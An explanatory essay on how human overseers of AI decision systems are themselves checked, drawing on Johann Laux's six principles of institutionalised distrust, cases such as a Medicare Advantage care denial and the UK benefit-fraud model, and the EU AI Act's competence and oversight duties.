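# Who oversees the human overseers of AI: competence, rotation, collective decisions and appeals

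## What human overseers of AI do, and why they need checks of their own

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when something goes wrong. Public agencies and companies rely on it when software helps decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. An overseer may be a clerk who checks a single recommendation or an audit office that inspects thousands at once. Either can fail because they don't understand what they are checking, have reasons to ignore problems, or depend on the organisation they supervise. Anyone who relies on human oversight therefore also has to decide how to oversee the overseers.

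### One decision, from the estimate to the appeal

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, covered her through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. An algorithm had estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on day 17 the insurer stopped paying for her care. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the medical news outlet STAT that more than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

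The algorithm produced a number, and Security Health Plan then had to decide whether to act on it. Anyone there who could read Walter's notes and keep the payments going could have exercised *first-degree oversight*, which is human involvement that can change an AI-supported decision while it is still open. Continuing to pay on day 17 would have been an *override*, a human decision that replaces or rejects the system's output. The judge exercised *second-degree oversight*, which is review that happens after the decision and can only correct it.

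Getting that kind of correction can take a long time. One patient in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* lost two appeals, then lost again before an administrative law judge at a hearing her insurer did not attend. She could still appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court.

Audits are also second-degree oversight, but an auditor looks at many decisions together. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), an employee reviews each flagged request and approves or declines it, and the department calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". The employee does not see the model's risk rating or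 know that the model flagged the request. To guard against human bias, the department also mixes in requests from a control group, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

This keeps the rating from swaying the employee, but it also limits the employee to judging the request in hand. Nobody can tell from a single file whether the model flags one nationality too often, so somebody has to count across many files. DWP runs its own statistical fairness checks. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, has pointed to growing concern about the fairness and transparency of these algorithms, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It sought assurances from DWP and took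 no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### Layers, gates and switches

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the work of overseeing AI into three layers. Its main example is a hospital where an AI tool marks possible bleeding in head scans.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
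- **Systemic oversight** deals with how the system behaves over many cases. A designer notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces rules and contracts. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining.

In DWP's scheme, the employee handling the file provides real-time oversight, the statistical checks provide systemic oversight, and the National Audit Office comes closest to providing compliance oversight. Gaube and colleagues want these layers to share information, which makes sense because a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake can protect their own patients, but somebody else has to suspend the tool or tell the vendor. Systemic and compliance oversight will usually come too late to help any given patient, but they change later decisions.

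Overseers also differ in what happens when they do nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare some overseers to a gate and others to a switch. At a gate, usually called "human in the loop", the process waits for a person, as a flagged request waits for the DWP employee. At a switch, or "human on the loop", the output takes effect unless someone steps in, as when a computer gives its operator a few seconds to veto. A careless person at a gate at least leaves a signature, while carelessness at a switch leaves no trace, because a careful person also does nothing when the output is fine. Baum and Laux add that a person in either position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

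### Effective oversight and legitimate oversight

Oversight is *effective* when it reduces harm, which Gaube and colleagues assess by whether harms become less likely and less severe. It is *legitimate* when the overseers are entitled to their power and are accountable for how they use it. Oversight can have either quality without the other.

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog. A powerless group can still do harm by giving people false reassurance. In-Mind's *Human oversight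 of AI* asks readers to choose between a hospital that fully automates its treatment plans and one where doctors review them. Most people would presumably feel safer in the hospital with the doctors, whether or not the doctors ever catch a mistake.

The reverse also happens. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami described users who investigate and publicise algorithmic harms that formal audits miss. These users can do a lot of good, but nobody appointed them and a company is free to ignore them. Gaube and colleagues would not count them as overseers, because their definition requires that someone has explicitly assigned the role. An engineer who secretly corrected a hospital's AI outputs, and had so far always been right, would also be effective. But the patients would not know the engineer existed,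 and would have nowhere to complain after a first mistake.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does a seat on a committee whose advice goes nowhere.
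- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and follow through. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose self-control simply because the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
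- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have power, knowledge and self-control, and makes things worse.

Sterz and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so in their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. By the same conditions, it is unfair to hold people responsible for harm they had no power to stop or no means of seeing. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers are blamed in this way and become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations.

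Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list, treating it instead as something that makes the conditions easier to meet. They also say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given job requires. That is reasonable for a definition, but it means that anyone testing a real overseer has no pass mark to use.

According to the published facts, the insurer in Walter's case had the power to keep paying, and the medical notes existed. Either nobody looked at the notes properly or somebody had a reason not to act on them. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the two failures need quite different remedies.

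### The competence problem

Overseers have a competence problem when they lack the skill, information or attention to find errors. The best-known form is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. Even diligent overseers can be prone to it. Sterz and colleagues point out that if a system has been right for months, it is rational to turn to other work. Each week without a disaster then strengthens the habit. The output can also bias the judgement meant to check it. For example, a judge who has already seen a high reoffending score will tend to notice the facts that fit it.

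*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is when people override correct outputs because they distrust an accurate system or trust themselves too much. Since overseers can err in either direction, the number of overrides is a poor measure of their performance. An overseer who rarely overrides may have automation bias or a good system, and one who often does may be vigilant or stubborn. Telling these apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily work usually nobody does. One solution is a planted-error test, in which someone places known mistakes among the cases.

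An older argument, about automated industrial plants and aircraft, suggests that the problem goes deeper than bias. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor the machine. But even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. So the system needs an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from disuse, although an emergency will demand more skill than usual.

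Bainbridge argued that where a computer can follow fully specified rules, it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

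Bainbridge's argument applies to people who must quickly check a machine that is better than they are at the task. A reviewer doesn't need a computer's abilities to doubt that a woman who cannot dress herself is ready to live alone, and someone who reviews a month of decisions has time that a control-room operator lacks. Bainbridge also offered remedies, such as a short period of manual control in every shift or practice on simulators, and remarked that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The point about fading skills applies more or less unchanged to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also argues that overseers stay competent through practice, but that AI now does the work that gave them that practice.

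*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore ignore an AI's advice just when it would help them most. Decision-makers who know this about themselves should, on this view, commit in advance to following the advice. Even if this is right, someone must first establish that the advice is better than human judgment in that kind of case, and then keep checking that it stays better. Overseers would still be needed, but they would oversee the system as a whole rather than single decisions.

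### The incentive problem and capture

Overseers have an incentive problem when they could find errors but have reasons not to look, report or intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after every override may lead people to let a doubtful output pass. The EDPS mentions the fear of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Sometimes one person has conflicting duties, like a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them.

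An overseer's employer may also have a financial interest in weak oversight. According to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of the STAT investigation that included Walter's case, insurers used the predictions to cut off care and maximise profits. In a company like that, a reviewer who catches more errors costs the employer more. Better training doesn't change this incentive, so a legal duty to appoint competent overseers, such as the one in the EU AI Act, can solve at most half of the problem.

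*Capture* occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it should be overseeing. It can happen without bribery. If an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor becomes a little more likely to leave out doubtful findings because it wants to be hired again the next year. A watchdog that gets most of its information from the agency it watches faces a similar risk, even if everyone involved is honest.

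Capture can reach auditors as well as frontline reviewers, so adding another layer of review does not solve the problem by itself. An auditor with the same incentives as the reviewer will let the same errors through, and those errors will then have an auditor's approval. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed six principles for building distrust of overseers into the design of oversight institutions.

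## Johann Laux's six principles for designing oversight

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that some of the people who oversee AI will be incompetent or badly motivated, and asks which rules would limit the damage. He applies the same thinking that lets citizens of a democracy rely on officials without knowing whether they are honest, because voters can remove a corrupt minister, courts can convict her and newspapers can report what she did. Laux wrote his doctorate on designing courts that use collective intelligence, according to his Oxford Internet Institute profile.

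### How distrust can produce trust

The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997) that democracies create a culture of trust by building distrust into their institutions. Regular elections presuppose that rulers may need replacing, and independent courts presuppose that officials may break the law. People who know that these remedies exist can take the risk of trusting. Sztompka added that the effect is strongest when people use the remedies only after a serious breach of trust.

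Laux also draws on the criminologist John Braithwaite, who similarly argued in 1998 that people can be more trusting in daily life if their society builds enough distrust into its institutions. One of his examples is the jury, where twelve citizens are harder to corrupt than one, and nobody has to accuse any particular juror of being corruptible. Similarly, a hospital can require a second signature on risky decisions without accusing the doctor who signs first.

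None of this means that citizens should distrust their governments. In *Rethinking political distrust* (2019), Bertsou treats citizens' distrust of political institutions as a threat to democracy and distinguishes it from the "liberal distrust" that theorists consider beneficial. Laux similarly distinguishes an institution that deserves trust from one that merely has it. He cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. Such trust can be misplaced. Laux wants to make the oversight itself trustworthy and hopes that trust will follow, since nobody can create trust on command.

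Sztompka's advice to use distrust sparingly fits some safeguards better than others. An appeals body acts only when someone appeals, while a rule that three people must approve every decision takes up staff time even if everyone is honest. Laux doesn't say how often each safeguard should operate, although this will matter a lot to whoever pays for it.

Sztompka found at least twelve democratic principles that involve some distrust, from fixed terms of office to judicial review and open communication. Laux condenses them to six, because overseeing AI is a much narrower job than governing a country. Several of the legal principles, such as litigation and due process, fit under his heading of justiciability and accountability. Another of the twelve, "universalism and fairness", has no obvious counterpart among the six.

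### Four ways in which an overseer can fail

Laux pairs each of the two degrees of oversight with the competence problem and the incentive problem, and labels each pair with a letter. The table adds an example of each pair.

| | First-degree oversight | Second-degree oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Competence problem | **A:** a radiologist doesn't notice that the AI missed a bleed | **B:** an auditor lacks the statistics to detect biased treatment recommendations |
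| Incentive problem | **C:** a claims reviewer has a quota that leaves no time to read the medical notes | **D:** an auditor goes easy on a developer in the hope of another contract |

The letters let Laux match each principle to the failures it should remedy.

Automation bias may affect the two degrees of oversight differently. Laux cites research by Logg and colleagues, who found that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgement, or had expertise in forecasting. Laux infers that an untrained person who hears an appeal may be more prone to automation bias than an untrained caseworker. The caseworker compares the AI's output with her own opinion, whereas the person hearing the appeal compares it with somebody else's and so may find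 it easier to accept the output. This is only an inference from research on advice in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that an appeal will correct automation bias.

### What each principle should fix

*Justification* should help with all four problems. Public authority needs reasons, and Laux counts competence among them, because people accept an official's power partly on the assumption that the official can do the job. He therefore largely agrees with the scholar Ben Green, who wants public agencies to produce evidence that their human oversight works. The skills an overseer needs depend on the post. A doctor who chooses treatments with AI's help must know both medicine and how to work with the system, while someone who audits the same system may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

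For problems C and D, Laux proposes testing how incentives and motivation affect overseers' performance. Such a test can reveal an incentive problem but can't remove it. If reviewers with a quota miss more errors than reviewers without one, somebody still has to abolish the quota, and that person may well be the manager who introduced it.

Laux was more concrete about testing in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He imagined a company that hands its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to confirm it has instructed her well. To find out whether the instructions work, someone would have to test whether she uses them as intended. He would like researchers to evaluate every such policy, but he conceded that this is slow and costly and that businesses may not be able to wait. Testing overseers on a small sample of cases with planted errors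 would be a cheaper compromise.

*Periodical mandates* are appointments that end on a fixed date. Laux applies them only to second-degree oversight, and expects them to do harm as well as good. An auditor who has no prospect of reappointment has less reason to please the developer, which helps with D, but loses the chance to build experience, which makes B worse.

*Collective decisions* should help with C and D because, as Braithwaite argued about juries, someone who wants a favourable decision has to win over several people instead of one. Laux gives this effect a plain plus, which seems generous. Jurors come from separate households and workplaces, but three reviewers at the same insurer share an employer. If that employer profits from denied claims, all three have the same reason to overlook wrongful denials.

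Groups may also help with A and B, but Laux marks this effect as uncertain. If three reviewers each judge 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right in about 78% of cases (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three defer to the same AI recommendation, however, they make the same mistakes and the majority does no better than one person. Laux also warns that discussion can polarise a group or amplify its members' errors, so much depends on whether the members vote, pool separate judgements or argue until they agree. Two people are almost always too few for this kind of gain, so he suggests adding a third to the EU's two-person check on biometric identification if the check is meant to improve judgement.

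*Limited competence of institutions* uses "competence" in its legal sense, meaning powers, not skill. It rests on the suspicion that institutions tend to expand, monopolise decisions and abuse their powers. In AI oversight, Laux expects technical knowledge to be the main route to expansion. If one audit body seems to understand AI better than everyone else, other institutions will defer to it, whatever its formal powers. He proposes having several second-degree bodies with comparable technical ability, so that they can check one another. He expects this to help with D, and possibly with B. He acknowledges that it is hard to justify taking a decision away from a competent body to give it to a less competent one.

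*Justiciability and accountability* let people challenge an overseer's decision and hold the overseer responsible. Appeals address first-degree failures (A and C) because they reopen the original decision. Liability can also apply to second-degree overseers, so Laux marks all four problems as improved. Doctors already face malpractice claims, and he suggests considering similar claims against other overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence.

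Liability can fall on the wrong person, though. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux used Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who protects the technology by absorbing the blame. His example was the safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She had been streaming a television show. Laux did not excuse her, but he asked why she could have a phone in the car and why anyone would design such a boring job. If the law punishes only the driver, the company has little reason to redesign the job. Liability for overseers would therefore work better if whoever set their working conditions were also liable.

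The last principle, *transparency*, concerns the oversight as well as the AI. Laux wants organisations to disclose whether a human is really involved, since they have an incentive to pretend one is. They should also disclose when overseers use AI themselves, and with what methods and data, and share the results of any tests of their overseers in terms lay people can understand. He gives transparency a plus for all four problems. For example, people can appeal more effectively if they know how the oversight was supposed to work and where it failed.

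The table below shows how Laux expects each principle to affect each problem. A plus means the principle should reduce the problem, a minus means it should make the problem worse, and a question mark means he considers the effect highly uncertain. A dash means the principle does not apply.

| Principle | A: first-degree, competence | B: second-degree, competence | C: first-degree, incentives | D: second-degree, incentives |
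|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | + | + | + | + |
| Periodical mandates | – | minus? | – | + |
| Collective decisions | +? | +? | + | + |
| Limited competence of institutions | – | +? | – | + |
| Justiciability and accountability | + | + | + | + |
| Transparency | + | + | + | + |

All the uncertain and negative entries are in the competence columns. This is unsurprising, because the principles are borrowed from constitutional design, where the main fear is that people will abuse power. Splitting power among several people makes abuse harder, but it doesn't teach them skills such as reading a head scan.

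Where a principle applies to both A and B, the entries are the same, and likewise for C and D. This is a little disappointing, because the matrix was meant to fit remedies to particular kinds of overseers. Laux replies that differences shouldn't be expected at this level of generality but may well appear in a particular AI system. That is fair, but it leaves most of the fitting to whoever designs the local oversight.

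*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats oversight as a problem of organisational design, but focuses more on the overseer's daily work. Overseers should know that they may override the AI, and their training should include cases in which it is known to be wrong. When they decide, they should be able to see how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. Overriding should not hurt their careers when their employer measures how many cases they get through. This last demand directly addresses problem C, which Laux addresses mainly through external checks, namely tests, colleagues, appeals and publicity. But none of these four measures would stop an auditor from going easy on a developer in the hope of another contract.

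### Rotation against experience

The clearest conflict among the six principles is between periodical mandates and justification. Suppose an auditor has inspected the same developer for six years and earns a good part of its income from this client. It knows which logs are incomplete and which engineers answer honestly. If the law brings in a new auditor, the replacement will be more willing to report problems because it has no friendly relationship to protect, but less able to find them because it doesn't know the developer as well.

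Laux accepts that some loss is unavoidable. He suggests a balance, for example some rotation with a minimum level of competence required of every auditor. This would at least prevent the worst outcome, in which an independent but incompetent firm replaces a knowledgeable one.

But a minimum level protects only general competence. An examination can establish that the new auditor understands machine learning and statistics, but not that it knows this developer's systems, which is the knowledge lost in rotation. Having the old and new auditors work side by side for a period would address this more directly, although the old auditor could also pass on its bad habits.

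Laux does not say how long the mandate should last, or whether the whole firm has to leave or only the people who did the inspection. He also does not say who sets the minimum level, how they test it, or how soon an auditor may return to a former client. The wait before returning matters if there are few qualified auditors. With three auditors and three developers, for example, an auditor that loses a client this year may want it back in a few years, and so still has a reason to stay on good terms.

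It also matters who chooses the next auditor. The people who live under an elected official's decisions choose her successor, but the company being inspected may choose its own next auditor. In discussing notified bodies, the organisations that EU law authorises to assess whether products meet legal requirements, Laux notes that developers will be able to choose their auditors. Even if a rotation rule meant that an auditor gained nothing by pleasing its current client, it might still gain a lot from a reputation for being easy to work with. Rotation would protect independence much better if a regulator assigned the auditors.

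A regulator could measure both sides of the trade-off. To estimate how much skill is lost when auditors are replaced, it could give the outgoing and incoming auditors the same records, some with planted errors, and compare how many each group finds. To estimate the benefit of ruling out reappointment, it could give similar records to auditors who hope to be reappointed and to auditors who can't be, and compare how many of the errors they report. The test would work only if the auditors didn't know which records were part of it, since anyone will be strict when they know they are being tested.

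### Whether overseers should compete

Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers "could prove to be effective" in preventing one oversight body from becoming too powerful. His example is aviation, where he says Airbus and Boeing competed to develop the best approach to automation. Airbus chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing chose "soft automation", in which the pilot can override the system.

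The example does not fit very well, because Airbus and Boeing make aircraft and don't inspect each other's. Their rivalry may show that competition produces different designs, but it doesn't show that competing inspectors inspect more carefully. An airline also has a strong reason to want safe planes, because it suffers badly if they crash, whereas a developer that buys an audit may only want the certificate.

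Boeing's later history also complicates the example, because two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux recalled that people first blamed the pilots, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down and "the pilots had no chance". On his account, then, a manufacturer known for letting pilots override the automation sold a plane whose pilots could not override it in these crashes. The crashes show that passengers cannot rely on a company's general design philosophy, and that somebody outside the company has to check what it built. They don't prove on their own that competition with Airbus caused the fault.

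For AI audits, the more serious danger is that developers will pick the most lenient auditor. Strict auditors would then lose business, and those that survived would have become less strict. Laux partly anticipates this when he warns that auditors may "play ball" with clients to win repeat work. He also expects competition to help with problem B only to the extent that providers compete on competence, but he does not explain what would make them do so.

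Publishing each auditor's test results, in line with Laux's transparency principle, would not be enough, because a developer that wanted an easy audit could use them to find the weakest auditor above the legal minimum. Publication would help if the auditor were chosen by someone who wants errors found, such as a regulator, an insurer that pays for accidents, or a public agency about to buy the system. Competition between auditors is promising under these conditions, but it probably makes D worse if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

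### Companies and AI agents

Laux wrote the principles mainly for public institutions, and says only that they can still be relevant to private ones. A company can easily adopt some of them, for example by asking three people to make a decision or by setting up an appeals body, as Meta did with its Oversight Board for content on Facebook and Instagram. Justification is harder to apply to companies. A public agency owes reasons to the citizens in whose name it acts, and courts or parliaments can demand them. Laux cites Reuben Binns's argument that private organisations also owe a justification to the people their systems make decisions about. Even if they do, a rejected job applicant usually can't compel an employer to give one unless the law provides for it.

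Frances Walter's insurer was in between, as a private company running a public programme. She eventually got a judge to review her case. Appeals worked there because the public programme required them, and a company without that obligation might never have created them.

AI agents are a newer difficulty for oversight because they carry out a series of steps by themselves, while older systems typically produced one output for a person to assess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that humans can't approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It says people should instead decide at defined intervention points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable.

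This applies institutionalised distrust to the agent, but somebody still has to judge whether the agent is reliable enough to work with fewer approvals. The organisation that uses the agent saves money with every approval it drops, so it has an incentive to read the performance data generously. Following Laux's principles, the organisation could, for instance, publish the data and leave the decision to a group that doesn't benefit from the savings. The Singapore document also includes AI-assisted oversight among its methods, which makes Laux's demand that overseers disclose their use of AI more pressing than in 2023.

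### Deciding what counts as an error

Testing an overseer requires a standard for which decisions are correct. Laux thinks setting one is manageable for safety, where avoiding deaths and injuries is an uncontroversial goal. It is much harder for fairness, because people disagree about which outcomes are fair.

Laux gave an example in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. The developer of a hiring system sets a rule that the group with the lower selection rate must reach at least 80% of the other group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system suggests interviewing four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, which breaks the rule. But the overseer may feel that three against four is fair enough. If she objects, her supervisor may tell her that it's roughly the same. With so few applicants, interviewing one more woman would raise the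 ratio to 100%.

Anyone using this case in a planted-error test would have to decide whether letting it pass is a mistake. It is under the developer's rule, but a statistician might say that twenty applicants are too few to reveal anything about the system. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, who was also on the podcast, objected that industry has moved on from such metrics and now starts from an organisation's goals and values. That may be so, but the organisation would still have to judge these seven invitations by those values.

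Laux responds with modesty about what a justification can prove. He warns that written reports on AI and its oversight can create "illusions of normative certainty". He also distinguishes between asking an institution to produce good outcomes and asking it only to remove obstacles to them, such as bias or bribery. The second aim requires less agreement about fairness. Two people who disagree about the 80% rule can still agree that the overseer should not lose her job for raising the question. But this approach does little to settle whether she was right to raise it, which matters to an applicant who was not invited.

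### Expectations without measurements

Laux anticipates the effects in his table but did not test them by running an experiment or comparing institutions that follow the principles with institutions that don't. The table also doesn't show how large any effect is, so an agency with a limited budget cannot use it to choose between a third reviewer and an appeals office. The positive effects also depend on each other. Laux notes that accountability relies on information from justification and transparency, so an agency that adopted only the appeals would probably benefit less than the table suggests.

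Laux's defence is that general assessments of human oversight will most likely remain unavailable because AI systems and their overseers differ too much. He therefore recommends investigating each local use. This is reasonable, and it means the table is best read as a list of hypotheses. Under his own principle of justification, an agency that adopts rotation or group decisions should have to show that they work in its own case.

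In 2023, Laux thought it would go too far to read a duty to run such tests into the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. He wanted the law's accompanying technical standards to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. The international AI standards published by then contained no further guidance on making oversight effective. In the 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, he said that the International Organization for Standardization was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it.

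## The competence requirement in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Laux published his principles in 2023. The final Act, adopted in June 2024, makes part of his first principle binding, because any organisation that uses a *high-risk* AI system will have to assign competent people to oversee it. High-risk systems include software used in hiring, education and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

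Suppose a city council buys software that ranks job applicants, and one of its recruiters uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the company that developed the software is the *provider* and the council is the *deployer*. The recruiter is the human overseer, and both organisations have duties towards her.

### How the duties divide

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the software company must supply its product in such a way that the recruiter can do five things:

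- Understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly. She might need to know, for instance, that it often misreads foreign diplomas.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. If an applicant scores 82, she has to know whether that is a probability, a percentile or neither.
- Ignore, override or reverse the output, for example by inviting the applicant ranked sixtieth.
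- Intervene in the software's operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The company has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build some safeguards into the software and leave others for the council to carry out. For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14(5) also requires a check by two people.

The five abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. None of them concerns intentions, so a recruiter who dislikes foreign applicants could have all five.

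The council's main duty is in Article 26(2). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The table shows how the work is divided between the two organisations.

| | Software company (provider) | Council (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enables the recruiter to understand the software and read its scores | Picks a recruiter with the necessary competence and training |
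| Power | Makes it possible to override a ranking and stop the software | Gives the recruiter the authority to do so |
| Working conditions | Identifies oversight measures for the council to carry out | Supports the recruiter and organises its own staff |
| Problems during use | Receives the council's reports | Monitors the software, keeps its logs for at least six months, and suspends it if it may present a risk |

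Oversight can still fail if only one side does its part. If the software has an override button but the recruiter needs her manager's permission to press it, the company has probably complied and the council hasn't, because she lacks authority. Fault is harder to assign if the company's manual assumes ten minutes per application and the council allows two. The council could argue that staffing is its own business, because Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but a recruiter with no time to read the applications hardly has "the necessary support".

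### What applies now

As of October 2026, the council does not yet have to comply with either article, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

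Until then, the Act's only general rule on staff competence is Article 4, on *AI literacy*, which means the skills and knowledge that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can do. Article 4 applies to ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, but the Omnibus has weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also added that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". A council that offers its recruiters a short online course would therefore probably comply, even if they learn little from it.

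The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. This is a reasonable argument about a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails. It is less convincing for a council that lets software influence who gets a job, and the stricter duty in Article 26(2) still applies in such cases. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to choose people who "have the necessary competence". These people must already know enough when they are chosen, whereas Article 4 only requires an employer to help its staff learn.

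Data protection law already restricts what the council can do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits some fully automated decisions about people, with exceptions such as consent. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's decision rests decisively on it, even if someone at the bank can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make what the GDPR treats as an automated decision. A recruiter who approves every ranking might therefore cause legal trouble for the council well before December 2027.

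The Commission has so far given little guidance on what competent oversight involves. Its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, published in May 2026, cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidance on how to comply was to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

Under the draft guidelines, a tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire, as the law firm Hayes Solicitors explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. Having an overseer therefore doesn't exempt the council from the duty to make sure the oversight is competent.

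Laux and Ruschemeier worry about a different exemption in the Act, which lets a provider decide for itself that certain tools are not high-risk. It may do so, for example, because a tool isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. But someone who has finished her own assessment may still abandon it too readily when the software disagrees. If the provider wrongly exempts its tool, the oversight requirements never apply.

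The EU is having *harmonised standards* written, which should eventually translate the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications. Their delay was one of the reasons for the Omnibus. Laux and Ruschemeier noted in 2025 that these standards might suggest ways to make overseers aware of automation bias, but that they had not yet been published.

### No qualification, pass mark or test

Even after December 2027, the council will have a lot of freedom. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 names a degree or certificate that the recruiter must hold or specifies what share of the software's mistakes she must catch, and the council has no explicit duty to measure how many she does catch. It could appoint an experienced recruiter, send her on the software company's training course and plausibly claim to have met the requirement without testing whether she can find mistakes.

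Some of this vagueness is sensible. The Act covers both recruitment software and systems used in asylum cases, and no single test could fit both. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly warn against prescribing specific measures in advance for every use. But the legislator could have required a test and left its content to each deployer.

### Knowing about a bias and avoiding it

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it. The recruiter could understand a warning about automation bias and still accept nearly every ranking because she has 200 applications to get through before lunch. Halving her workload might reduce the bias even if she had never heard of it.

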